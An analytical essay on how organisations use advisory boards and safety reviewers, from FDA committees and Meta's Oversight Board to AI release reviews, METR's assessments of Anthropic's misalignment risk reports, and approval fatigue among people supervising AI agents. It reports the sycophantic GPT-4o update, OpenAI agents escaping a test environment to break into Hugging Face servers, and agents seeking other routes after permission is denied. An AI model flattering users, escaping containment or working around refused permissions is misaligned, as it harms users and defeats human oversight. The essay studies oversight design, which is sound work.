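In 2025 the FDA went against three of seven advisory committee votes, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports these figures from the investment bank Jefferies. The FDA approved two drugs that its advisers had opposed and rejected one they had supported. Seven votes are too few to establish a change. If the underlying rate were still 16%, chance would produce three or more disagreements in seven votes about 9% of the time. The agency may also have sent its advisers harder cases that year.

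### Avoiding advice by not asking for it

The evidence that FDA advisory committees meet less often is much stronger than the evidence for any fall in how often the agency agrees with them. Committees reviewed 55% of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2010 but only 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. Even if the agency had followed every vote in 2021, its advisers would have had no say on 94% of that year's approvals. A reviewer who catches most faults but sees few of the faulty outputs has the same problem, except that here the FDA controls what its advisers review.

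*FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) describes a study of 482 drugs approved between 2010 and 2021. Advisory committees reviewed 114 of them, and 10 of those had received a negative vote. Because the sample includes only approved drugs, it leaves out every drug that a committee opposed and the agency turned down. The 91% of reviewed drugs that were approved without a negative vote is therefore not a measure of how often the agency follows its advisers.

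Avoiding unwelcome advice is only one possible reason for the decline. Meetings take a lot of preparation, and the agency may have saved them for harder questions or relied more on its own staff. The pandemic may have disrupted some, although virtual meetings were fairly easy to arrange. A scoping review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets the decline as a sign that the agency seeks outside advice strategically. But it bases this on the study by Daval and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence. In 2025 at least one senior official, George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, openly wanted fewer meetings. He said of committee reviews of individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed," but later appeared to retreat from this. The agency held no committee meeting on a drug application between July 2025 and the end of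 April 2026.

Requiring the FDA to explain its decisions not to consult a committee did not prevent any of this. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, points out that the FDA must either send a new drug to a committee before approving it or summarise in writing why it did not. The agency can satisfy that rule with a general explanation, because it has published no criteria for anyone to check the explanation against. Daval and colleagues want it to publish such criteria. An organisation using AI could write them as triggers for review, such as any new product for children or any change that removes a safeguard. It could also let the board choose a few other decisions to review each year. Managers can design a project to fall just outside the triggers, but they cannot avoid the board's own choices that way.

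### Who writes the question and who answers it

The FDA writes the questions its committees vote on. Daval and colleagues found that the wording varied a good deal even when the underlying decision was the same. For the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, the FDA asked whether approval should wait for the results of clinical trials. The advisers voted yes, and the agency approved both drugs before the results came in. A member who votes to wait may think the drug probably works or probably doesn't, so a vote on delay is less informative than a vote on the evidence.

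*FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) quotes a commentary in which Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, suggests that the FDA's real question is "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" She infers this from the pattern of approvals after negative votes. If she is right, a negative vote is useful to the agency as a list of problems to solve. There is nothing wrong with asking for such a list, but the advisers should know that they are providing one.

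In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after 10 of 11 committee members voted against it. The agency used accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market based on its effect on a disease marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that officials had told the committee the agency was not considering that route. The officials later told congressional investigators that they had relied on data that were not available when the committee met.

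The committee had therefore answered a different question from the one the agency decided, so the approval overruled it less directly than it first appears. That does little to justify the process, because the new data and the new legal route were both good reasons to consult the advisers again, and nothing obliged the agency to do so. A charter could provide that advice lapses if the proposal or the evidence changes materially, and that the organisation must then ask again before it acts.

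The choice of members can matter as much as the wording. When the FDA revived its committees in 2026 under new leadership, it scheduled two meetings of its cell and gene therapy committee, which had only four standing members. BioSpace reported that the agency could wait until two days before each meeting to name the temporary members who would fill the other seats. Late appointments leave outsiders little time to check for missing expertise or conflicts of interest. In July 2026 another panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, a result that suited the health secretary's agenda. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that substantive evidence of benefit and safety was lacking. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest the week before, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. This doesn't prove that anyone picked the members for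 their opinions, but the suspicion is hard to dispel when officials control appointments.

Stricter rules on conflicts of interest also have a drawback. In April 2025 the FDA moved to stop employees of drug companies from serving as committee members. A consultant quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* called the aim admirable but thought the change might have reduced access to specialised knowledge. One compromise is to let people with a stake give evidence and answer questions without voting.

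Members are also less likely to object if the organisation can remove them for it. In June 2025 the US health secretary dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines, and appointed replacements. A board that needs periodic renewal also has to keep in favour with whoever renews it. The FDA's cancer drug committee, for example, would have lost its authority in September 2026 if the agency's head had not renewed its charter for two years, as FDA's *Advisory Committee; Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal* (2026) records. Fixed terms that end at different times, with removal only for misconduct, give members more protection.

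### What a reply is worth at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board avoids some of these problems. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Board to review its decisions about what people may post, and pays for it through a trust. Both users and Meta can bring cases to the Board, and the Board chooses which to hear, so Meta cannot keep it away from a subject by not referring cases. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how the member decided a case.

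If the Board decides that a particular post should come down or go back up, Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. But a single post matters little to a company with billions of users, and the rules and systems that led to a wrong decision will go on producing others. The Board can only recommend changes to those rules and systems, and Meta can decline.

Meta must reply publicly to the Board's policy recommendations within 60 days. The reply assigns each recommendation a level of commitment, such as "implementing in part" or "assessing feasibility". Meta then reports on its progress twice a year and gives each open recommendation a status. Writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) states that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, a count that includes any refusals.

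The appendix to the same report covers 89 recommendations. Meta lists 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and 2 as needing no further updates. Meta can list a recommendation as complete without doing everything the Board asked. For all eight of the completed recommendations on transparency, it had committed only to partial implementation.

The Board often attaches its own test to a recommendation, in a sentence that begins "The Board will consider this implemented when". For example, Meta had replaced CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow how posts spread, with the Meta Content Library. The Board asked Meta to make sure that the new tool was at least as good, and would count this as done when a representative survey found that at least 75% of users could reasonably carry on their research or start new work. Meta's update mentions user feedback,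 new types of data and a public log of changes, but no survey. Meta then called the recommendation partially implemented, marked it complete and said it would provide no further updates.

In a related recommendation, the Board asked Meta to give former CrowdTangle users access to the new tool within three weeks of their application. To check this, the Board wanted a list of those users and how long each had waited. Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy, and marked this recommendation complete as well. Privacy may be a good reason to withhold the list, but a reader counting completed recommendations would count this one as a success even though Meta refused to supply the evidence.

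Meta counts a recommendation as complete when it has finished the work it chose to do, while the Board counts it as implemented when the stated result has occurred. An organisation can avoid this confusion by having its board write a test for each recommendation and letting the board or an auditor decide whether the organisation has passed. The organisation could still refuse a recommendation, but it would have to record that it had refused.

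The duty to reply has probably had some effect. Turner reports that Meta, after guidance from the Board, gave users more specific notices when it removed posts following government reports. Over a year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Meta chose this example itself, and nobody knows what it would have done without the Board. Still, outsiders can measure this change, unlike a promise to take the advice into account.

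Meta also keeps some control over the agenda, because it can ask the Board for an opinion on a policy question and choose how to word it. In November 2025 the Board agreed to advise on Community Notes, a programme in which users add context to potentially misleading posts. Meta asked about expanding the programme outside the United States, and Turner describes the task as advising on which factors to consider and how to weigh them. This can be valuable, but it differs from advice on whether to expand the programme at all.

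### Private advice: OpenAI and the erotic mode

OpenAI announced an expert council in October 2025 to advise on how ChatGPT affects people's emotions and mental health. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, and added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It did not commit to publishing the council's advice or responding to it. The council therefore has a right to comment, which is the lowest level of formal authority.

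The council's first test came hours after the announcement, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. After critics objected, Altman replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members objected unanimously, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to gain access. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

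By the end of March OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The sequence of delays is only weak evidence that the council brought this about.

OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. That delay came before the council's January objection, so the objection can't explain it. In early March the company postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. It also acknowledged technical difficulties and internal concerns, which might have included the council's. But it still planned to release the feature. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* said, "Getting the experience right will take more time."

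The decision to shelve it, later in March, had several causes that would have been serious without any council. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports the following:

- Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which engineers found hard to filter out.
- The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests.
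- Some employees doubted that the project fitted the company's mission.
- Some investors saw little profit in it and a large risk to the company's reputation.

The company was also facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The error in estimating ages was enough by itself to stop a launch. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which could have meant 12 million children among some 100 million under-age users a week. Android Authority attributed the decision to staff and investors and did not mention the council.

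The council may have contributed, but the two signs of this are weak because employees had raised similar concerns themselves. OpenAI said it would first carry out long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, which was one of the council's two main concerns. The decision also came within weeks of the newspaper making the objection public, so the advice may have affected investors and staff as news more than it had affected executives in January.

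We can say with more confidence that the council's objection did not change the decision at the time. The objection was unanimous, yet the company kept working on the feature for about two more months. A record of what executives intended before and after the January meeting would settle the rest.

The council does seem to have influenced smaller matters. OpenAI says it consulted individual members on its parental controls, and that they helped decide which controls to build first and shaped the tone of its messages to families. A count of accepted suggestions could therefore make the council look influential, even though the company did not act on the one reported objection to a whole product.

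A more recent group has somewhat better terms, because it plans to publish its recommendations and no company can dissolve it. In September 2026 nine mathematicians began advising OpenAI, and any other AI company that asks, on how to release mathematical results responsibly. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), the group is based at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton. Its members are unpaid. Companies can still ignore the recommendations, but once these are published, outsiders could notice. The well-being council's objection, by contrast, reached the public only because somebody told a journalist.

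### Resigning in protest

Board members can resign when an organisation bypasses them. In the spring of 2022, most of the outside AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted against even a limited trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones as a defence against school shootings. Nine of the 12 board members resigned. Axon paused the project at about the same time, after widespread criticism, so it is unclear how much the resignations achieved.

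Several members of the FDA's committee also resigned over aducanumab, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. The approval stood, but the FDA, unusually, published a detailed response to the committee's objections. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, was among those who resigned, and he then helped to write both of the studies by Daval and colleagues. Readers may want to bear his resignation in mind, although both studies used public records that anyone can check.

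A threat to resign works only if the organisation would lose something from the resignation, usually the credibility it gained from having the board. It also works only once, because the members who leave give up their access and the organisation can replace them with people less likely to object. It is therefore a poor substitute for a right to publish, which lets members put an objection on the record and stay on the board to do so again.

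### Whether boards should stay advisory

Accountability is one good reason not to give such boards the final say. A company's directors answer to courts and shareholders, and a regulator's head answers to elected politicians, while advisory board members usually answer to nobody for the results. If the board decided, the leadership could blame it for a bad outcome, and the British "decision gap" would reappear at the top of the organisation.

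But if the leadership keeps responsibility for the decision, that is a reason to make it reply to its advisers. Outsiders can hold OpenAI responsible for a decision only if they know what its advisers told it. A public answer leaves the decision with the leadership and stops the company from claiming that nobody warned it. The FDA's rebuttal on aducanumab is a useful model because it addressed the committee's specific concerns. Daval and colleagues compare such a document to the answers agencies must give to public comments when making new rules. Whoever writes it takes on much the same duty to give reasons as a judge who departs from a jury.

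Another objection is that consulting a board is slow. Paul Romness, who runs a drug company, told BioSpace that the FDA's own teams often reach a definite answer long before the agency can organise a public meeting. Tidmarsh complained that the meetings meant "a tremendous amount of work" for the agency and the company. A delay of months is a real harm when a product could save lives, and a technology company that waits for a quarterly meeting may lose its market.

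Much of this delay comes from asking late. Altman announced the erotic mode in October, and the council's reported objection came in January, when a reversal would have been embarrassing. If OpenAI had asked the council before the announcement, the advice would not have delayed anything. Deadlines also help if they apply to both sides. A board might have two weeks to advise and the organisation two weeks to answer. The organisation could proceed if the board missed its deadline. If the advice arrived on time, the organisation would have to answer it before launching, even if that took longer than two weeks, but it would not need the board's agreement.

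The third reason is that a board's expertise covers only part of the decision. Psychologists can judge whether erotic conversations are likely to make lonely users dependent, but they may know little about filtering software or the company's finances. A board can also be wrong on its own subject. A binding vote would have turned the peptide panel's narrow majority into policy, and a permanent veto would have kept some drugs off the market after there was better evidence.

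A board can have authority over only part of a decision. OpenAI could have left the launch to its executives but required them to answer the council on emotional dependence, with evidence, before any release. If the council found the answer inadequate, somebody independent of the product team could have examined that one point. The executives could still have decided that the benefits to adults outweighed the risk, but they would have had to say so publicly and state how large a risk they were accepting.

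## Giving safety reviewers a place in an AI company's release decision

OpenAI consulted its Expert Council on the erotic mode only after announcing it. People who test models inside an AI company are better placed to influence a release, because they use the model before the public does. But the decision-maker also considers test scores and user data, which may conflict with the testers' judgement. This conflict arose in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT.

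### The GPT-4o update

The update made OpenAI's model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week after the launch, explains what went wrong.

OpenAI checked each update in four ways. Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked to the model in sessions they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user could cause. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. OpenAI could block a launch based on the safety evaluations, but it used tests for problems such as deception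 mainly to track progress. No launch test covered sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

According to OpenAI, events went as follows:

1. The company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.
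2. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version.
3. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style.
4. OpenAI considered holding the update back on the strength of the testers' impressions alone, but decided to launch because users had responded well.
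5. It released the update on 24 and 25 April, a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test with users was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied on ratings similar to those that had helped train the model to please people. The testers applied a different standard. They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy, so they had some of the separate information that makes a reviewer worth listening to.

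OpenAI now says the launch was "the wrong call", but the testers had given it little to act on, because an impression that something is slightly off doesn't identify a fault to look for. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell how much weight their impressions deserved. The company could have postponed the launch for a few days, asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, and built a test from those.

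OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. These promises change what counts as evidence, but OpenAI did not say who would give the approval or whether a tester could withhold it, so testers may still have only a right to comment. One way to check the promise would be to count the launches OpenAI has since delayed when testers objected and the numbers looked good.

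### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI has a more formal procedure for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI rates a capability High if it is enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it is enough to open up new ones. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

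OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's safety leaders, reviews whether safeguards are adequate and can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protections. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (2024) that the board committee can also delay a launch over safety concerns.

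The leadership has to accept or reject the group's recommendations, which makes them close to advice that must be answered. The framework provides for an internal record of the group's reasoning, but it does not commit the leadership to publishing its reasons for a rejection. The group also cannot block a launch by failing to answer. The first version of the framework, from 2023, allowed the leadership to decide without the group so that the group could not "filibuster".

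The Safety Advisory Group does not appear in OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. The framework covers severe harm, so a change to a chatbot's personality could probably go ahead without reaching the group. OpenAI has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is a good reason not to let the product team decide alone which updates need a review.

The group also depends on other people for its evidence and on the company's leaders for its place in the company. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, reported in 2025 that the group's own leadership rotates in one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Short terms also make it easy to replace a leader. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk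 Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Those groups may do the work equally well, but a company can weaken its reviewers by reorganising them, without rejecting a recommendation.

California law now supports part of this procedure. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet that requirement. The law can therefore hold a company to its own review process, but if that process lets executives reject the reviewer's advice, the company still complies when they do so.

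The board committee may have a stronger legal footing. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity when they make safety and security decisions. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. No such rule applies to the testers' managers, who are responsible for delivering a launch.

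Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They then shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. Because the officer had to agree, the role had more formal authority than an adviser's, though the officer still worked for the chief executive.

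The policy's third version, adopted in 2026, gave the reviewers less to enforce, according to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin charges that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility is reasonable because last year's tests are often obsolete. But a reviewer who finds the assurance insufficient is in a weaker position if no rule requires the company to act on that finding.

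Google DeepMind's written procedure comes closest to giving reviewers a veto. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework require a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the external launch of a model that reaches certain dangerous capability levels. Internal councils must approve the safety case. Google's executives presumably choose who sits on these councils and could overrule them, and the framework does not commit the company to publishing a council's reasons or disclosing a refusal.

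### What METR's verdict could change

None of these internal reviewers is independent of the company. Anthropic has sought an outside opinion from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models.

METR sometimes tests a model before its release. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR also used background information and a little extra evidence from Anthropic, and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This estimate of what the model can do is useful to a company deciding on a release, but it is not a recommendation on whether to release the model.

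METR's later reviews concern Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company argues that the risk from its models is low. In August 2026 Anthropic argued this about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had argued.

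But they reached this conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR agreed with the company's conclusion, but its main reason for agreeing will no longer hold as models become more capable, and it doubted the parts of the argument that the company would then have to rely on. A count of agreements would record this review only as support for the company. A designer should therefore record whether an expert reviewer accepts the reasons as well as the conclusion.

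The public could not check the verdict, because METR had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples missing from the public version led METR to view the company's safeguards less favourably than it would have from the public evidence alone. METR had seen only the report, and described its review as relatively lightweight.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. To its credit, it made no redactions, and METR changed some wording after the company's feedback but none of its conclusions. Even so, a company with this right could suppress the harshest reviews, and outsiders might never know they existed, which affects what readers can infer from the reviews they see.

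METR's verdict appeared on 20 October, three months after the date it applied to, and METR had no power to make Anthropic withdraw or restrict a model. It had no such power in May either, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Such verdicts have their effect by being public, since customers, lawmakers and employees can use them, and a company that expects a public review may prepare a better argument.

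The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the October review, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Akinai Kanehiro's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Level Internal Access* (2026) reports that the six staff can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic had committed to this change in September, so the harsh passages of the October review can't have caused it.

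The first results under greater access came in November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

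In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly where the gaps are, but must still take much of the reasoning on trust.

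That is a larger problem in AI than in accounting, where an auditor applies settled rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because there are no agreed methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. If she is right, METR is offering an expert opinion, and other experts need the evidence to judge it. Companies have legitimate secrets, some of which would help malicious users. But Anthropic's stated reason here was to protect its lead over competitors, which is a weaker justification for withholding evidence about catastrophic risk.

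Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules on accountants' independence would probably disqualify METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. Gyges is right about authority, but that doesn't make the reviews worthless, since METR has twice published doubts about Anthropic's arguments while Anthropic controlled its access.

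OpenAI began a similar pilot in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI with defined limits on their access. Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, so it can at least tell readers what it could not examine. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers nonetheless thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised.

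A review at release can come too late, even if the reviewer has full access, because companies first use their models internally, where a misaligned model could do damage. METR (2026) argued in June that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this risk than assessments of one model at its public launch. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A veto over releases could not have prevented that, because the agents were still in testing.

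### Reviewers whom the company can dismiss

The investigation of that break-in led to a dispute about the reviewers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 2 October, news outlets, including Tech Times UK in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), were reporting that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI publicly confirmed the dismissals a week later.

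The two sides disagree about why the researchers were dismissed. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

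Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. An AI company needs rules on confidential information, and an employee can break them while doing valuable safety work. But a company that wanted to punish its critics would probably cite the same rules. To judge between the accounts, someone independent would have to see what the researchers shared, what their instructions permitted, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by employees who didn't work on safety.

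The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety. Nobody has published a measurement of such an effect. It could occur even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because the remaining reviewers don't know exactly what was permitted. A reviewer who is unsure whether emailing an outside evaluator could get her fired will send fewer such emails, and the evaluator may not notice that information is missing.

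The uphold rate would not reveal a chilling effect on reviewers, since it rises when they drop objections they expect to lose. To detect one, a company could compare the number and seriousness of objections before and after a dismissal, and let an outside body survey the reviewers anonymously.

Legal protection is only partial. California's frontier AI law forbids retaliation against certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to people inside the company with power to investigate. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, even if the company invited it in. Before an evaluation starts, the company could specify in writing what its staff may tell the evaluator without asking, and name someone who can decide doubtful cases within a day. It could also require the board's safety committee to approve the dismissal of any safety reviewer. This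 would take the decision away from managers whose products the reviewer had criticised, though it would not protect a reviewer who had leaked secrets.

### A veto or an accountable executive

The GPT-4o episode seems to support giving testers a veto. The testers noticed something the metrics didn't show, and the people who overruled them worked for a company that benefits when users like its product. An executive weighing a vague worry against a launch has reasons to discount the worry whether or not it is correct.

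If every tester had a veto, the most nervous one would decide whether to release an update. Suppose ten people test an update that is fine, and each independently has a 10% chance of finding it slightly off. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, so it would have spent much of that time dealing with false alarms.

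A veto is more useful when missing a harm would be much worse than wrongly blocking a release, and OpenAI's two kinds of review differ greatly in this respect. The company could withdraw a sycophantic chatbot within days, though some users may have acted on bad advice in the meantime. If a model teaches people how to build a weapon, withdrawing it does not remove that knowledge, and a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot withdraw the model. The case for a veto is therefore much stronger for the dangers that the Safety Advisory Group reviews, but the group can still only make recommendations.

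As with advisory boards, accountability is a reason to leave the decision with executives. A safety reviewer who blocks a useful medical model doesn't have to answer to the patients who would have benefited. Competition is another reason, because the public may be no safer if a careful company holds back a model and a careless one releases something similar a month later. Amodei makes the related argument that a company has far more influence on other companies' safety practices if its own models are at the frontier. This argument has some merit, but it could justify almost any release. A company that relies on it should have to explain in writing why waiting would not reduce the risk.

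A veto also does little if the chief executive can replace the person who holds it, so moving the final decision to someone else only helps if they are harder to pressure. At OpenAI the board's safety committee is the obvious candidate, because its members must disregard stockholders' interests in safety decisions and can already delay a launch. If the Safety Advisory Group advised against deploying a model with dangerous capabilities, the launch could stop automatically until the committee had ruled on it. Executives would still make every undisputed decision, but the committee would settle their disagreements with the reviewers.

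The directors would know less about the model than either side, so they might approve whatever the better-prepared side proposed. To prevent this, the reviewers would need to present their objection to the committee themselves, and an outside evaluator who had seen the same evidence could give a second opinion before the committee ruled. METR's doubts about Anthropic's argument would have been more useful before such a ruling than they were in October.

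For ordinary behaviour problems, a short hold is enough. A tester who thinks something is off about a model could stop the launch for a few days while she collects examples and someone builds a test. The executive would then review her examples and decide whether to launch. If he launched anyway, he would have to record why.

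## Keeping reviewers from approving model outputs by habit

A tester who can hold a launch may need to do so a few times a year, but someone supervising an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands and changing files, may have to approve or refuse an action every minute. No command runs without the supervisor's approval, yet supervisors approve nearly everything. When researchers plant a dangerous command among the ordinary ones, most supervisors approve that too.

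### Why a reviewer stops refusing

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that reading a command properly takes 20 seconds while clicking "approve" takes 2. A reviewer who reads everything spends an extra five hours for each dangerous command she meets. Reading the other 999 commands doesn't change her answer. She learns from experience that reading is a waste of time, which is true for almost every command.

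Refusing is also more trouble for her than approving, which takes one click and lets the work continue. A refusal stops the task, she may have to explain what she wanted instead, and the delay matters more when she has a deadline. She may also soon face another request, because agents look for another route when a user denies permission, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. The study also warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a company shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a sign that the user trusts the agent.

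Often the screen doesn't show what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative prompts in 31 of 290 user reports about agents that work with files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, and reading the request more slowly would not reveal the danger. In 80 of the reports, users had let actions through automatically. Some had switched the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

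Other reviewers give up their veto over one type of command at a time by choosing "Always Allow". In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose this option just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully.

### The Claude Code experiment

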